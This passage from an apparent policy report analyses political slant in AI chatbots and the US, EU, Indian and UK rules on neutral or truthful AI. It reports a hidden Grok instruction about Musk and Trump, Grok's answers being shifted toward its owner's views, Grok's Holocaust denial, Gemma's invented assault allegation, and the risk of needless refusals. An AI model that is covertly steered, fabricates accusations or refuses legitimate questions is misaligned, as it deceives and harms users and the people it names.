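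The February instruction clearly fails a test that requires the same rule for all sides. It is hard to imagine xAI defending it if it had named two prominent Democrats instead of "Elon Musk/Donald Trump". The test works less well where the facts differ between cases. Google wanted variety, which would have been harmless if the rule had applied only to requests that left ethnicity open, so the rule needed exceptions based on history.

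Evidence is most useful for correcting answers on questions of fact. The states could show Musk that Grok had the ballot deadlines wrong. But Musk also promised to fix a statement about political violence that research supported. After the July changes, Grok instead associated the left with more violent incidents since 2016. An honest correction would have reported both incidents and deaths, since they are different measures.

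What most threatens Western civilisation depends on what one values, so evidence can't settle the question. Musk fairly objected to Grok simply naming misinformation, but replacing that answer with his own view made the same mistake. A legitimate correction would have made Grok describe several serious answers and the values behind them, regardless of whose preferred answer came first.

The three tests work better together than separately, and a developer could make them easier to apply. Whenever it changes the model's political answers, it could publish its reason and the model's answers to a fixed set of questions before and after the change. The set should include mirror-image questions about both parties and some questions about baseball.

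## May governments require AI to be neutral or truthful?

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump issued in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two principles. The order cites an AI model's images of Vikings as one reason for the change, and also mentions a model that wouldn't misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

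One principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The other, ideological neutrality, forbids models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

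That exception gives vendors considerable freedom. They can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt or evaluation results, so the order restricts a hidden slant more than a disclosed one.

The order binds agencies and reaches companies only through their government contracts. It says that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market. Trump sounded less hesitant at the signing, where he urged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

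### What a vendor has to show

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, turned the principles into purchasing rules in December 2025. In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to write the principles into every new contract for a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too.

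Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Large developers publish most of this already. For riskier uses, such as a public-facing chatbot, an agency can also ask for system prompts, a description of what the filters block, the vendor's own bias tests, and details of any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government.

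M-26-04 sets no pass mark. An agency reads the documents and decides whether they are good enough. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum suggests testing for bias with paired prompts, which check neutrality but not accuracy.

The penalties are more definite. Agencies are to make compliance a condition of payment. If a vendor refuses to correct a problem, the agency can end the contract, and the executive order then requires the vendor to pay for removing the model.

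### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and they have worded the duty quite differently. The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) says a model's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". If the department finds a violation, the contractor gets time to fix it at its own expense before the department can withhold payment.

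The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, changed its position twice. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required "commercial efforts" towards neutrality and let the government run its own tests without disclosing their contents. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the June draft removed DEI as an example but required contractors to "ensure" compliance, not just make efforts towards it. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that technology companies objected.

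The final clause dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. If it ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor's share of the removal costs can't exceed 25% of the order's value.

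This clause took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a notice by the law firm Wiley. The Pentagon issued its own guidance the next day. By contrast, that guidance makes compliance with both principles mandatory, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. It also supplies template contract language that each part of the department can adapt. A company selling one model to several agencies may therefore have to meet an accuracy requirement under one contract and both accuracy and neutrality requirements under another. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

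The accord that Trump signed with six AI companies on 29 September 2026 doesn't appear to address this question. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits aimed at dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and mentions no commitment about how AI systems answer political questions. The accord is also voluntary.

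### Attorneys general and the FTC

State officials have tried to use consumer law instead. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a conservative website had asked chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Some chatbots had put Trump last, though Microsoft's had declined to rank anyone. Bailey suggested that the rankings might be a deceptive business practice and demanded internal records from all four companies.

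His complaint was weak because such a ranking has no correct answer. Someone who gives most weight to policy towards Israel will rank the presidents differently from someone who gives most weight to their remarks about extremists. A better answer would have explained this, but a poor answer to a mixed question is not fraud. Senator Marsha Blackburn had a much stronger complaint that autumn, when Google's Gemma model invented a sexual assault allegation against her and Google withdrew the model from its AI Studio website. An allegation like this can be checked, and defamation law already covers false accusations of crime.

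The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has developed a broader theory. In December 2025 Trump ordered it to explain how that law applies when states require companies to alter truthful AI answers. In the proposal it issued on 1 July 2026, the FTC argues that AI companies market their products as giving the most reliable answer they can, so a company deceives users if it steers a model away from the correct answer without telling them (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2026). The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that obeying a state law does not excuse a company, though it may be excused if it honestly discloses the model's aims.

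The main target is a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. The FTC (2026) argues that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed its original rules by then. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that even training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers might count as a violation.

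In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income clients, rejects the assumption that reducing bias reduces accuracy. The Center is right that less bias and greater accuracy often go together. If a lending model wrongly predicts that reliable borrowers from one town will default, correcting the bias also corrects the prediction.

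The part of the theory about hidden steering is more reasonable. But an agency that accepted it would have to apply it to everyone, including xAI for Grok's hidden instruction about Musk and Trump.

### India, the European Union and Britain

In February 2024 an Indian user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had called his policies fascist, and gave reasons. Its answer about Trump was more evasive. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said the answer about Modi broke India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal code. Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini might not always be reliable on political topics.

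On 1 March the ministry told companies to get its permission before offering "unreliable" AI models to Indians. It dropped that requirement within two weeks, after start-ups protested. By then Google had begun to restrict Gemini's answers about India's upcoming election.

The minister had one fair point, since a model that discusses the accusation against Modi but declines to answer the same question about Trump is not even-handed. But Gemini had accurately reported that some experts held a view. The government's reaction gave Google a reason to avoid the subject, and voters got less information about every party.

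European law mostly regulates how companies manage risks. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. They choose their own methods, but the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover if the methods are inadequate. In March 2024 the Commission used the act to ask Google, Microsoft and others how they were limiting false election information from generative AI. The EU's AI Act has strict rules for systems intended to influence how people vote, but ordinary chatbots aren't intended for that.

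Neither act requires political neutrality. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority tested four chatbots and found that in 56% of cases they named one of the same two parties as the best match. It warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice, but it didn't dictate what the chatbots should say.

Some European countries punish particular falsehoods. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in France. In November 2025, after Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X. The French law is easier to obey than a general duty to be truthful, because the evidence for the Holocaust is overwhelming and the law covers a narrow subject that publishers can identify in advance.

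Britain's Online Safety Act applies to chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another. It requires companies to deal with illegal material and to protect children, but it has no general rule against legal misinformation. A separate offence covers people who send messages they know to be false, intending to cause harm, so it would probably not cover a chatbot that gets a polling date wrong.

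### Public money, trust and market power

The best argument for the American order is that a government may choose what it buys. An agency's chatbot answers citizens on behalf of all taxpayers, and few people would defend a tax office whose chatbot recommended a political party. An agency can reasonably expect the same restraint from its software as from its clerks.

Conditions in a federal contract can affect other customers because vendors sell much the same model to everyone. In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its programme would pay for, but it couldn't use the money to control what the groups believed outside the programme. A contract that affects only the system prompt for federal users stays within that limit, but one that leads a company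 to retrain the model for all its customers comes much closer to violating it.

Vought says the purpose of M-26-04 is public trust. Democrats and Republicans both notice slant in chatbots' answers, so the concern about trust is real. However, people may not trust a neutrality standard that one party's appointees define and enforce. Publishing the government's tests would help, because members of the other party could run them too.

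Another argument is that a handful of companies now influence what millions of people read. Texas made a similar argument when it barred the largest social networks from removing posts because of their viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent that case back to a lower court, but a majority of justices said a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". Competition law is a better remedy for market power because it doesn't require officials to judge anyone's answers.

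### Free speech and vague rules

Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for a digital rights group in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Existing rules on drug labels and advertisements, the usual counterexample, concern what a seller says about its product. The FTC's theory treats an AI system's answer about history or politics as if it were such a claim, which would let the agency regulate answers on almost any subject.

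Officials can also be wrong, or change their position for political reasons. The US government's page on vaccines and autism changed in 2025 without any new discovery. A truthfulness rule enforced by the same government could have required models to follow the revised page.

It is unclear how far the US Constitution protects chatbots' answers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that some uses of AI are protected speech or editorial activity and others are not. That seems sensible, because a company's written decision about how its model should discuss abortion resembles a newspaper's editorial policy, but a wrong filing deadline that nobody at the company chose does not.

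Vague terms may do more damage than outright bans. The order defines DEI to include the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Experiments with fictitious job applications provide evidence on whether employers discriminate by race, and a model should report that evidence when a user asks. A vendor that could lose its payment over such an answer may prefer the model to say nothing. The period for correcting problems reduces this danger, because a company needn't lose its contract over one disputed answer. Agencies could reduce it further by counting needless refusals as failures.

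### Can the two principles conflict?

Suppose someone asks an Energy Department chatbot, "Have humans caused most of the global warming since the 19th century?" The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was that humans had caused essentially all of it. Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world", and many Republicans doubt that humans are the main cause.

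| Rule | "Yes, essentially all of it" | "Opinions differ" |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, truth-seeking | Complies | Violates, by hiding the state of the evidence |
| Executive order, neutrality | Complies, unless an official calls climate science a dogma | Complies |
| Energy Department clause, neutrality | Arguably violates, by disadvantaging a viewpoint | Complies |
| GSA's final clause | Complies | Probably violates |

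The principles of truthfulness and neutrality needn't conflict as the president wrote them. Stating a well-supported finding is not manipulation, and a developer who trains a model to follow evidence hasn't encoded a partisan judgement. The Energy Department created the conflict when it extended neutrality to every "viewpoint", because any factual answer disadvantages the viewpoint it contradicts. Testing with paired prompts would worsen the conflict if the department expected equally strong cases for human and natural causes of climate change.

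An official could also try to avoid the conflict by citing the truth-seeking principle, which requires models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is contradictory. In July 2025 the department published a report by five sceptical researchers who argued that natural variability makes the human contribution hard to establish. If that report counts as reliable information, a model that answers "opinions differ" might seem to comply. The order doesn't specify who decides which information is reliable.

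One added sentence would remove most of the problem: "An accurate answer to a factual question does not breach neutrality, even if it contradicts a party's position." The neutrality requirement would then apply to questions such as whether to tax carbon, and to the tone and effort of the model's answers. Disputes over reliability would remain. The contract could have an independent panel decide these, instead of the department buying the chatbot, and require the panel to publish its reasons.
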